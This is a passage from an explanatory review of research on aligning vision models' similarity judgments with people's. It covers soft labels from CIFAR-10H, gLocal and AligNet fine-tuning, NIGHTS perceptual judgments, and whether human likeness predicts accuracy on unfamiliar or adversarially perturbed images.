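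All these models are now old, and newer ones may fail on different tasks. The survey never named a model, so researchers could score a current one against the same human judgments, although people's expectations have probably changed too. More recently, *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a language model used in place of human participants gives answers that resemble people's, researchers tend to expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks. It cites models that can define a concept such as metaphor but often can't recognize examples of it, a failure other researchers have called "potemkin understanding".

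One remedy is to teach users where a model fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tried this by describing the kinds of question a model tends to get right or wrong. This notably improved people's predictions for some subjects, such as general facts about the world, but people also applied the descriptions too widely. Before the lesson, they expected the model to fail on 16 questions about moral scenarios, and afterwards on only three, possibly because the questions resembled a description of something the model did well. Similarly, lessons about mathematical questions seem to have made people doubt the model more on statistics and machine learning. Such descriptions may work better if they also name similar-looking questions that they don't cover.

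## Training vision models on human confusions and similarity judgments

Most of the models in the earlier experiments were not trained on human judgments. Researchers can test whether a model's similarities affect how well it generalizes by changing what it treats as alike and then testing it on new pictures. A model can generalize well without generalizing as people do. In the dinosaur tasks, human-aligned models did not consistently predict people's choices better than the original models, but they might still get more answers right.

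### About fifty answers per picture

An ordinary training label names one category as correct. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) replaced it with the spread of answers that people gave. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, covers the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Online workers gave 511,400 answers, about 51 per picture. The low resolution was useful because people seldom disagree about sharp photographs of such different things. Even so, about 30% of the pictures accounted for most of the disagreement.

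Training on these answers minimizes the cross-entropy. For one picture, this is the sum over all categories of the share of people who chose the category times the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives it. Suppose 60% of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. Two networks both give "cat" a probability of 0.60, but the first gives "dog" 0.39 and "truck" 0.01, while the second gives "dog" 0.01 and "truck" 0.39. If "cat" is the only label, both have a loss of 0.51. With the human answers, the loss is 0.68 for the first network and 2.15 for the second, so training also affects how the network divides probability among the categories other than "cat".

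Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional networks with each kind of label and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar pictures. The least familiar set, ImageNet-Far, included relatives of the original categories, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse". The table gives averages over the eight networks.

| Test pictures | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, human answers | Cross-entropy, single labels | Cross-entropy, human answers |
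|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 pictures | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Every network was more accurate on every test set when trained on the human answers. Peterson and colleagues stress that the benefit grew as the pictures became less familiar, which is true in percentage points, but the share of errors removed fell from about 6% on the CIFAR-10 pictures to 4% on ImageNet-Far. The improvement in cross-entropy grew from 29% to 38%. Part of that improvement probably reflects lower confidence, since the networks trained on human answers were much less confident when they were wrong.

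Any label that spreads probability over several categories could make a network less confident, so the researchers tested whether human answers added anything more by fine-tuning fully trained networks on several kinds of label. One method, mixup, blends two pictures and their labels. Another used the average human answers for each category, so that every cat had the same label. Networks fine-tuned on the answers to individual pictures best matched people's answers on pictures left out of the training. On a separate set of new photographs, the category averages did about as well. For VGG, the cross-entropy was 0.51 with the averages and 0.49 with the individual answers. For another network, PyramidNet, it was 0.32 with the averages and 0.35 with the individual answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning that cats generally look like dogs rather than from learning which cats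 do. This comparison didn't include ImageNet-Far, so it can't show whether human answers beat other soft labels on the least familiar pictures.

The researchers also tested adversarial attacks, which slightly change an image's pixels to increase the network's loss. After a one-step attack, accuracy averaged about 25% for networks fine-tuned on human answers and 21% for those fine-tuned on single labels. Five of the eight networks did better with human answers and two did worse. A stronger attack, which repeats the step many times, reduced accuracy to 1% with human answers and 0% with single labels. Fine-tuning on human answers slowed the rise in loss but gave almost no protection against the stronger attack.

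### Broad groups without losing near neighbours

CIFAR-10H covers only ten categories, while the THINGS odd-one-out choices cover 1,854 objects. But the THINGS choices mostly concern broad groups, and carelessly fitting a model to them can make it less useful. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) showed this by linearly transforming a model's embeddings.

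The "naive" transformation was trained to predict the human choices, with a penalty only on large weights. It kept the same nearest neighbour for 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Training on the choices does little to keep similar dogs together.

The alternative, gLocal, balances fitting the human choices against two penalties. The first converts each photograph's similarities to all the others into probabilities, with most of the weight on close neighbours, and penalizes any change in these probabilities. The second penalizes departures from a transformation that only rescales the whole space. With gLocal, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The table gives results for a large CLIP model.

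| Test | Original | Naive transformation | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices matched on THINGS | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Classification from five examples per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

In anomaly detection, a model receives examples of one class, such as cats, and has to pick out pictures of anything else. The score is the chance that the model rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random new cat picture, so random guessing would score 50%.

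The two transformations matched human choices equally well, but one lowered the model's accuracy in learning new classes by 20 points, while the other raised it by two. Models that score high on THINGS can therefore perform very differently on other tasks, because the score doesn't measure damage to the finer similarities.

gLocal helped most when the task depended on broad groups. In one test, the model learned 13 broad classes from five examples each and then had to classify pictures from subclasses absent from those examples. Its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. Networks trained only on ImageNet labels improved on tests of this kind, but hardly at all on the other classification tasks or on anomaly detection. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that these networks' embeddings may lack the concepts people use, in which case a linear transformation has nothing to bring out.

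As a control, they fitted gLocal to false choices, each an object that the person had not picked. The transformation then either did nothing or made the model substantially worse at the tasks, so the content of the choices matters. But beating a control with deliberately wrong answers is easy, and it doesn't show how much a model could gain without any human choices.

### AligNet: one teacher, many students

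A linear transformation can only reweight and recombine what a network already represents. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed whole networks instead. Fine-tuning the networks directly on the THINGS choices almost always made them worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example each, probably because they overfitted to the 1,854 pictures. The researchers therefore used the human choices to adjust a single "teacher" model, which could then label as many pictures as they needed. The method, AligNet, has four steps.

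1. The researchers fit a linear transformation to the embeddings of the teacher, a large SigLIP model. Its target is not each person's choice but the probability of each choice, as estimated by VICE, so the teacher also learns which triplets divide people. Its match with human choices on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, fairly close to the ceiling of about 67%.
2. The teacher embeds about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and a standard clustering method divides them into groups. Each new triplet has two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The researchers generated ten million triplets.
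3. The teacher's three similarities for each triplet become probabilities, calculated with the formula used for THINGS. These probabilities are the soft labels.
4. Each "student" network trains until its own probabilities are close to the teacher's, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation.

In one of the original classifiers, for example, lizards lay close to some plants because of their texture, colour or background. Suppose the teacher gives a similarity of 2 to a lizard and a frog, 1 to the lizard and a plant, and 0 to the frog and the plant. The probabilities for the three pairs are 67%, 24% and 9%. A hard label would record only that the plant is the odd one out. If the student has the first two similarities the wrong way round, its probabilities are 24%, 67% and 9%. The loss adds up p × ln(p/q)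 over the pairs, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Here it is 0.42, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. (The real method also rescales the student's similarities.)

The main students were three sizes of vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet labels, two DINO models trained on images alone, a smaller SigLIP, and CapPa, which was trained to write captions. None of them trained directly on human choices, so anything they learned about human similarity judgments came through the teacher.

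### Agreement with people at three levels

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a dataset called Levels, which contains odd-one-out choices by 473 people on ImageNet photographs, with five answers per triplet. Coarse-grained triplets show three different categories, fine-grained triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the majority.

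| Type of triplet | Agreement among people | Original models | Aligned models | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 62 | 35–57 | 66–69 | 55 | 61 |
| Fine-grained | 66 | 41–63 | 59–63 | 59 | 61 |
| Class-boundary | 89 | 70–94 | 93–94 | 89 | 90 |

Agreement rose most on the coarse-grained triplets, where the largest ViT went from the lowest score, barely better than guessing, to the highest. Fine-grained agreement also rose for every student except the older DINO model, which stayed at 62.9%. The fine-grained gains are a little surprising, because the THINGS choices contain so little information about fine differences. The two Gemini models roughly matched or slightly beat the better unaligned vision models, but both are now outdated, so their scores don't show how current models would do.

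The aligned models can exceed the 62% agreement among people because people's unusual answers lower that figure, as they would a noise ceiling based on individuals. The researchers compared each person's answer with the most common answer of the other four people, and each model's answer with the most common answer of all five.

Suppose that, on every triplet, 70% of people would choose one picture, 20% another and 10% the third. If a two-way tie counts as half a match, an individual would match the most common choice among the other four people about 62% of the time, as observed. A model that always chose the most popular picture would match the most common choice among all five about 88% of the time. Real triplets vary, so 88% isn't an estimate of the true maximum, but the aligned models may still have considerable room for improvement.

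AligNet also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues treated a slow answer as a sign of uncertainty in people, who took longest over the coarse-grained triplets (a median of 3.3 seconds) and were quickest on the class-boundary ones (2.0 seconds). The researchers used entropy to measure the models' uncertainty. Entropy is highest, at 1.10, when the three pairs in a triplet are equally probable, and it falls to 0.11 when the probabilities are 98%, 1% and 1%.

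On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation between the original models' entropy and people's response times ranged from −0.01 to 0.18. After AligNet, it was 0.48 to 0.51 according to the main text, but close to 0.4 according to the supplement. Either figure is higher than the correlation between response times and people's disagreement on those triplets (0.33), perhaps because five answers give only a rough measure of disagreement. Students whose teacher had not been adjusted to human data had lower correlations for every model and type of triplet, so the human data contributed to this result.

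### New classes and difficult photographs

The researchers then kept each network fixed, trained a simple linear classifier on its embeddings, and measured accuracy before and after AligNet. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets included birds, flowers, and indoor and outdoor scenes. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at recognizing pet breeds.

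The four BREEDS benchmarks test whether a classifier can extend a broad class to new subclasses. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from pictures of Dalmatians and schnauzers, then be tested on poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved accuracy on all four benchmarks for every type of model tested.

This is impressive, but the new subclasses were out-of-distribution only for the linear classifier, not for the network underneath it. BREEDS and AligNet both take their images from ImageNet, so the fine-tuning had already included photographs of the test breeds, without their names, and had probably moved many of their representations closer to those of other dogs.

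BREEDS closely matches what models learn from AligNet. A network that started from random weights and trained only on the AligNet triplets did as well as the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS benchmarks. But its accuracy was only about 27% when it had to learn all 1,000 ImageNet classes from one example each, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size. It had learned broad groups from the triplets, but much less of the detail needed to tell classes apart.

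ImageNet-A is a better test of unfamiliar data, because it consists of natural photographs that people recognize but models tend to misclassify. Accuracy rose for every model in the main comparison, and CapPa gained the most, 9.5 percentage points. In the supplement's wider comparison, the average gain was 5.6 points. The average gain was only 1.8 points on noisy, blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and other depictions. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. For the newer SigLIP 2, the effect across the out-of-distribution tests was negligible or harmful.

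The original training made a much bigger difference than AligNet did. A ViT trained on ImageNet labels scored 15% on ImageNet-A after AligNet, while a CLIP model of the same size scored 50% without it.

### How much comes from the human choices?

A student trained with AligNet gets both the human adjustment and the knowledge of a large model trained on captioned images. To separate these effects, a control called UnAligNet uses the same procedure without the human adjustment, so its students learn from the original teacher. The table shows how often each student matched the majority on the coarse-grained triplets.

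| Student | Original | Unadjusted teacher | Human-adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, small | 40.1% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| ViT, base | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT, large | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

Learning from the unadjusted teacher raised the seven students' average agreement from 44% to 55%, and learning from the human-adjusted teacher raised it to 67%. The human data account for a little over half of the total gain, but this share varies widely between students. For the three ViTs, about two thirds of the gain came from distillation alone, which fits the earlier suggestion that networks trained on ImageNet labels lack some of the relevant concepts. DINOv2 became less like people when it learned from the unadjusted teacher, so its improvement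 depended entirely on the human adjustment.

The human adjustment matters much less for accuracy. On one-shot classification, the accuracy gap between the two teachers' students was far smaller than the gap between AligNet students and the original models. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that the teacher and the distillation method account for a large part of the improvement. The human choices still seem to help a model learn new classes a little, since the human-adjusted teacher gave the better result in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a statistically significant advantage.

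The choice of triplets had a larger effect. Students trained on random triplets did consistently and substantially worse at one-shot classification than those trained on triplets chosen by cluster. Choosing two pictures from one ImageNet class and one from another worked as well as using clusters. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing two pictures that clearly belong together with a third that doesn't belong with them.

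The researchers report no BREEDS or ImageNet-A results for UnAligNet students, so the cause of the gains on those benchmarks remains unclear. Some students overtook the teacher on one of the BREEDS benchmarks, which the researchers see as a hint that the human data matter. But a student can evidently overtake its teacher for other reasons. In the table above, the unadjusted teacher scored 50.2% on the coarse-grained triplets, and six of its seven students scored higher without any human data.

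Testing the existing UnAligNet students on BREEDS and ImageNet-A would easily settle the question. It would also help to adjust a teacher using a list of which categories belong together, such as the hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels. If that teacher's students did as well as AligNet's, the benefit would come from broad categories, which researchers can get without collecting similarity judgments.

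In one student, a ViT, the human adjustment changed the similarities between pictures within a category, not just the broad groups. The researchers selected 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single category, on which the AligNet and UnAligNet versions of the ViT disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures were in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and at −0.12 with the UnAligNet version's. The UnAligNet version seemed to separate pictures by superficial features such as colour or style. This experiment exaggerates the typical difference between the two versions because it used only extreme disagreements and told people to ignore superficial features.

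### Judgments of pictures that differ slightly

The THINGS choices mostly concern what objects are. For *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) collected judgments about pictures that show much the same thing. People saw a reference picture and two generated variations, which might differ in pose, perspective, colour or the number of items, and chose the variation closer to the reference. The researchers wanted judgments that are nearly automatic and that everyone shares. Such judgments avoid much of the disagreement found with random triplets. The dataset, NIGHTS, has about 20,000 triplets.

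Training on these judgments pushes the chosen variation closer to the reference than the rejected one, by at least a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 0.05, and the chosen and rejected variations are 0.30 and 0.32 from the reference. The gap is 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tested whether fine-tuning models on human similarity judgments helps them on other tasks. The fine-tuned models did better than the originals on many tasks but worse on some others. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), the tasks that improved included counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object, and dividing a picture into regions. These tasks depend on the number and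 layout of things in a picture, which the judgments also cover. Performance could plausibly suffer on tasks that require a model to ignore differences in number or layout. Identifying a bird species, for instance, requires treating a perched bird and a flying one as the same kind.

*Beginning with You* (2025) reverses the usual order of training. It trains the image encoder of a CLIP model on the NIGHTS judgments first and on captioned images afterwards, and reports that this improves the model's representations. This suggests that perceptual judgments can be useful at the start of training as well as at the end.

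Training on one level of similarity may have little effect on another. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested AligNet on human judgments of small, distorted patches of images. Agreement with those judgments changed very little, and mostly improved. DINOv1 got slightly worse on one of the test's two parts, where its agreement on one group of distortions fell from 85.2% to 84.9%. The effect was probably small because AligNet mainly changes a network's last layers, and this test used the early ones.

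How fine-grained the judgments are also affects what else a similarity score can predict. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared models' agreement with human similarity judgments to how easily people could interpret the models' features. Agreement on coarse-grained judgments correlated strongly with interpretability, while agreement on fine-grained judgments, including NIGHTS, showed no significant correlation. The reported p-values imply that the fine-grained comparisons included only six models, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the results don't support treating human similarity as a single quality that a model has more or less of. Before fine-tuning a model on human judgments, it makes sense to decide which differences between pictures matter for the task and collect judgments about those.

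## Whether closeness to human similarity predicts performance on unfamiliar data

AligNet, the fine-tuning method of Muttenthaler and colleagues, raised accuracy on some unfamiliar pictures. Researchers can also check, without training anything, whether existing models whose similarity judgments are closer to people's do better on unfamiliar data. This can cover hundreds of models, but they also differ in size, training data and accuracy.

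### Why both high and low agreement might help

Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a few labelled examples. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) used information theory to derive a prediction about it. They measured agreement as the share of questions of the form "is x closer to y than to z?" that two observers answer alike, which is similar to the measure Soares and colleagues later proposed.

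Suppose Alice can see a new object and Bob can't, but both know the same n other objects. Alice tells Bob where the new object belongs by answering such questions. If their similarities match perfectly, the number of answers Bob needs grows in proportion to d × log n, where d is the number of dimensions. If a share ε of Alice's answers are wrong in Bob's space, Bob is in the position of someone at the end of a telegraph line that flips that share of the signals. Each answer then carries only C bits of useful information:

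C = 1 + ε × log₂ ε + (1 − ε) × log₂(1 − ε)

Bob therefore needs at least 1/C times as many answers.

| Agreement between Alice and Bob | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 times as many |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 times as many |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times as many |

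At 10% agreement, Bob can reverse every answer and be right 90% of the time. Performance plotted against agreement should therefore form a U, with its lowest point at 50%.

The argument applies to ordinary labels if they follow human categories. Suppose people label a picture of a cat "animal" and a picture of a car "vehicle", and a model labels pictures of a dog, a horse, a truck and a bus by copying the label of the nearer example. A model with human-like similarities places the dog and horse near the cat, and the truck and bus near the car, so it gets all four right. A model that wrongly places the horse near the car and the bus near the cat gets two right, which is no better than guessing. A model with completely reversed similarities gets none right, but it would get all four right if it copied the label of the farther example.

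However, the reversed model would have to account for the reversal, and ordinary classifiers tend to give nearby items the same label. It is also hard to imagine a network that recognizes objects well but consistently places dogs closer to cars than to cats. So the theory gives good reason to expect high agreement to help, but weaker reason to expect low agreement to help real models.

### What 491 vision models showed

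Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested the prediction on 491 vision models, all from 2022 or earlier, using Peterson and colleagues' six sets of similarity ratings. They measured few-shot learning on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with 1 to 80 examples per category. The five models that agreed most with people did far better than the others at every number of examples.

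They also looked at accuracy on ImageNet-A, on ImageNet-R (paintings, toys, statues and other depictions) and on ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches). The table compares three groups of five models, chosen by how well their similarities correlated with the human ratings.

| Test pictures | Highest agreement | Closest to average | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
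| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The results form a U, but the analysis put its bottom at the models' average agreement, whereas the theory puts it at 50%. The low-agreement models may also have done well for a different reason than the theory gives. Their embeddings could contain the information people use but weight it differently, and a classifier trained on a few examples can partly correct the weights. The groups had only five models each, so one family could have a large effect. The BEiT transformers, for example, all had very low agreement but learned well from few examples.

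Agreement with human similarity judgments, measured on photographs, was less strongly connected with few-shot learning for pictures of clothing than for CIFAR-100, and the connection was weaker still for handwritten digits. Agreement predicted less as the new pictures became less like photographs, which limits its use for predicting performance on unfamiliar data.

### How accuracy can create the correlation

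Agreement with human similarity judgments could go with good performance on unfamiliar data without contributing to it. Models that are more accurate on ordinary photographs usually do better on unfamiliar ones too. Among the 491 models, ordinary ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on the three unfamiliar sets. More training data can both raise accuracy and bring a model's similarities closer to people's. Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that training first on a larger version of ImageNet seemed to increase both agreement and few-shot performance.

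The six models below are invented. The last two columns show how far each model is above or below the value predicted from its ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Agreement with people | Accuracy on unfamiliar pictures | Agreement left over | Unfamiliar accuracy left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 18 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 70 | 44 | 22 | +2 | +2 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 40 | −2 | 0 |
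| D | 80 | 54 | 40 | +2 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 60 | 62 | −2 | +2 |
| F | 90 | 64 | 58 | +2 | −2 |

Models' agreement with human similarity judgments correlates at 0.97 with their accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. But each extra point of ordinary accuracy goes with one more point of agreement and two more points of accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. Once ordinary accuracy's predictions are subtracted from both measures, the correlation between what remains is exactly zero. If two of these models had the same ordinary accuracy, knowing which agreed more with people would not help predict which would do better on unfamiliar pictures.

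Sucholutsky and Griffiths made this correction for real models. They gave each model a U-shaped score, the squared distance of its agreement from the average, and correlated the score with accuracy on the unfamiliar sets while holding ordinary accuracy fixed. The correlations were small but statistically significant, between 0.15 and 0.24. Ordinary accuracy alone explains roughly 66% to 74% of the differences between models on these sets, and the published figures imply that adding the U-shaped score would explain only one or two percentage points more. This may understate the value of agreement for ImageNet-A, where plain agreement did better than the U-shaped score. The connection with few-shot learning was stronger, accounting for about 20% of the variance when models had one example per category.

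The correction for accuracy may be incomplete, because it assumes a straight-line relation and ignores differences in model size and training data. It could also remove a real benefit, if human-like similarities make a model more accurate and this accuracy helps on unfamiliar pictures. Only experiments that change the similarities within a network can separate these possibilities.

Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, also corrected for accuracy by measuring how much better each of 70 ImageNet models did on unfamiliar pictures than its ordinary accuracy would predict. They compared this with how closely each model's similarities between pictures matched activity in the human visual cortex. When the unfamiliar pictures had altered textures, models that did better than expected also matched early visual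 areas better. For higher visual areas, the connection appeared only when people had viewed synthetic images in the scanner.

### Deliberate attacks

The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, although they are sometimes called "natural adversarial examples". Adversarial attacks like those Peterson and colleagues used are a separate test.

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the accuracy of 118 models under adversarial attacks of three strengths with their scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score. Average similarity to human or animal behaviour explained 7.1% of the differences in accuracy between models under the weakest attack and had no significant relation to accuracy under the stronger ones. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13%. Many of the individual behavioural measures correlated negatively with accuracy under the stronger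 attacks. Measures related to shape and texture were the best predictors, but with so many measures, some would appear to predict accuracy by chance.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) examined the reverse question, whether making a model resistant to attacks brings its categories closer to people's. They took four networks trained to resist attacks and generated 1,008 images on which two of these networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers.

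On the images designed for them, the networks matched 48.6% to 51.3% of people's choices. Scores near 50% don't by themselves show that the networks did badly, because every human answer agrees with exactly one of the two networks being compared, so the four scores have to average about 50%. The informative result is that none of the networks did better than the others. According to the researchers' simulations, a network whose categories matched people's could have scored about 86%.

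A fairer comparison used 17 attack-resistant networks that had played no part in making the images. They matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Neither a network's size, nor its ordinary accuracy, nor its resistance to attacks significantly predicted its agreement with people. With only 17 networks, all highly resistant, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship. But it shows that a network can resist small changes to its pictures and still categorize strange images differently from people.

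### Local intrinsic dimension

In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose predicting both a model's likeness to people and its generalization from the number of directions in which a picture's near neighbours vary in the embedding space.

The estimate of dimension comes from the distances between a picture and its nearest neighbours. The distance to the farthest neighbour is divided by the distance to each of the others, and the estimate is 1 divided by the average logarithm of these ratios. With neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are 1.39 and 0.69, which gives a dimension of about 1. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, the dimension is about 4.7. The second estimate is higher because most points in a neighbourhood lie near its edge when the space has many dimensions. The real estimates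 use many more neighbours and average over thousands of pictures.

In the ConvNeXt family, networks with a lower local dimension tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy and to predict people's brain activity better. The pattern was somewhat weaker but still significant across 51 networks of four designs. Dimensions measured over larger neighbourhoods were poorer predictors.

The title is broader than what the experiment tested. In the experiment, "alignment" means how well a network's embeddings predict brain scans, not how well they agree with similarity judgments, and "generalization" means accuracy on new but ordinary ImageNet photographs. The dinosaur experiments give some evidence about behaviour, since networks whose embeddings varied in fewer independent directions predicted people's choices somewhat better.

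Size may again explain the correlation between local dimension and accuracy. The number of parameters correlated at −0.76 with local dimension and 0.95 with accuracy. If dimension and accuracy were related only through size, they would still correlate at about −0.76 × 0.95, or −0.72. Networks trained on more data also had both lower dimensions and higher accuracy. To show that local dimension predicts accuracy beyond what size and training data already predict, researchers would have to compare networks of the same size trained on the same data.

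### One network, eleven mixtures of training

Discriminative training teaches a network which label goes with an image, while generative training teaches it which images are likely. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between the two while keeping the network design and data the same for each test.

Their networks use the same outputs to classify an image and to estimate how likely the image is to occur. Suppose an image scores 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is 6/8, or 75%, and the total of 8 indicates how likely the image is. An image with scores of 0.6 and 0.2 also has a 75% probability of being a cat, but its total is 0.8, so its estimated likelihood is one-tenth as high. The researchers trained 11 versions, with the generative share running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and scored them on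 six measures of likeness to people.

| Measure | Generative share of the most human-like version |
|---|---|
| Which parts of a picture matter for recognizing it | 0.3 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Errors on distorted pictures | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Choosing shape over texture when they conflict | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Similarity of slightly distorted image patches | 0.6 |
| Spread of people's answers in CIFAR-10H | 0.8 |

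Chang Ortega and colleagues stress that neither extreme was ever the most human-like, but this alone is weak evidence. If all 11 versions were equally human-like and differed only by noise, an intermediate version would still score highest on all six independent measures about 30% of the time. The purely generative version also never learned the labels, which puts it at a disadvantage on any test that requires naming objects. The gloss results are more convincing, because mixtures near 0.5 did well across several embedding sizes.

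The gloss test also shows that comparisons between existing models can mislead. In earlier research, a generative network predicted people's judgments of gloss better than a discriminative one, but the two networks also differed in design. When the two shared a design, the purely discriminative version did better than the purely generative one.

On distorted pictures, the mixed versions made errors more like people's than either extreme version did. The experiment did not test whether similarity to people predicts accuracy on such pictures. The 11 versions would suit that test well because they have the same size and training data, but they still differ in accuracy on ordinary pictures.

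### Do the measures rank models alike?

The best mixture depended on the measure, and measures also disagree in larger comparisons. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared how 69 measures ranked 80 models. The average correlation between the measures was only 0.198. Measures that used the same human data agreed strongly, but scores for matching people's odd-one-out choices were closer to scores for an early visual area of the brain than to other behavioural scores. The two models with the best overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the brain measures.

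Some measures of human likeness barely distinguish between models. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that networks with very different designs and training predicted human brain activity about equally well. So a claim that human-like models perform better on unfamiliar data needs to specify how human likeness was measured, because another measure could give the opposite result.

Changing a model can still improve several measures together. Across nine networks, Mahner and colleagues found that AligNet raised agreement with human odd-one-out choices from 48% to 58%. It also improved predictions of activity in a higher visual area, from an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.40, although the training used no brain data.

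### What divergence from people could predict

Most of the evidence concerns how accurate a model will be on unfamiliar data, not how much its accuracy will fall. A model that drops from 90% to 60% falls further than one that drops from 60% to 50%, but is still more accurate. The comparison by Choksi and colleagues comes closer to measuring the fall, because it tests whether a model does better or worse than its ordinary accuracy would predict. So far, likeness to people seems to improve that prediction only a little.

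Similarity might be more useful for predicting *which* categories a model will confuse. If a network places lizards near plants, it may call a blurred lizard a plant. To test this, researchers could measure a network's similarities on clear pictures, use the similarity-choice rule to predict its confusions on distorted ones, and check whether human similarities predict those confusions less well. No one seems to have published such a test for a large set of models.

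Mistakes on an unfamiliar type of distortion may be harder to predict for networks than for people. Caglar and colleagues found that networks' most common wrong answers change with the type of distortion. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that people's patterns of confusion depended much more on how difficult a distortion was than on its type. A person's confusions on mildly blurred pictures may therefore be a fair guide to their confusions under an equally mild distortion of another type.

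People might also find it easier to foresee the failures of a model whose similarity judgments match their own. Xu and colleagues state that models with human-like errors are more predictable, but they did not test this. Data from Reznik and colleagues give a rough idea of how hard it is to predict a model's answers. A participant who assumed that one of the 17 networks would answer as they did would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 81% for the same assumption about another participant and 50% for guessing. However, the study did not ask participants to predict the networks' answers, and people might improve with practice.

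*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) provides indirect evidence from an experiment in which 480 people learned categories from machine teachers. People generally learned better when the teacher's similarity judgments were closer to their own. A teacher that made no errors but had a score of 0.3 for agreement with the learner's judgments was about as effective as one that was wrong 40% of the time but had a score of 0.8. This shows that shared similarity judgments can help people learn from a machine, but not that they help people anticipate its mistakes.

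Vafa and colleagues measured people's expectations of language models, but not whether those models' similarity judgments resembled people's. An experiment could combine the two by showing people some of a vision model's answers and asking them to predict its answers to new, distorted pictures. The AligNet networks and the control versions trained without human judgments would make a good comparison if both were equally accurate on the chosen pictures. If people predicted the AligNet versions better, human-like similarity would have a practical benefit even where it didn't improve accuracy.
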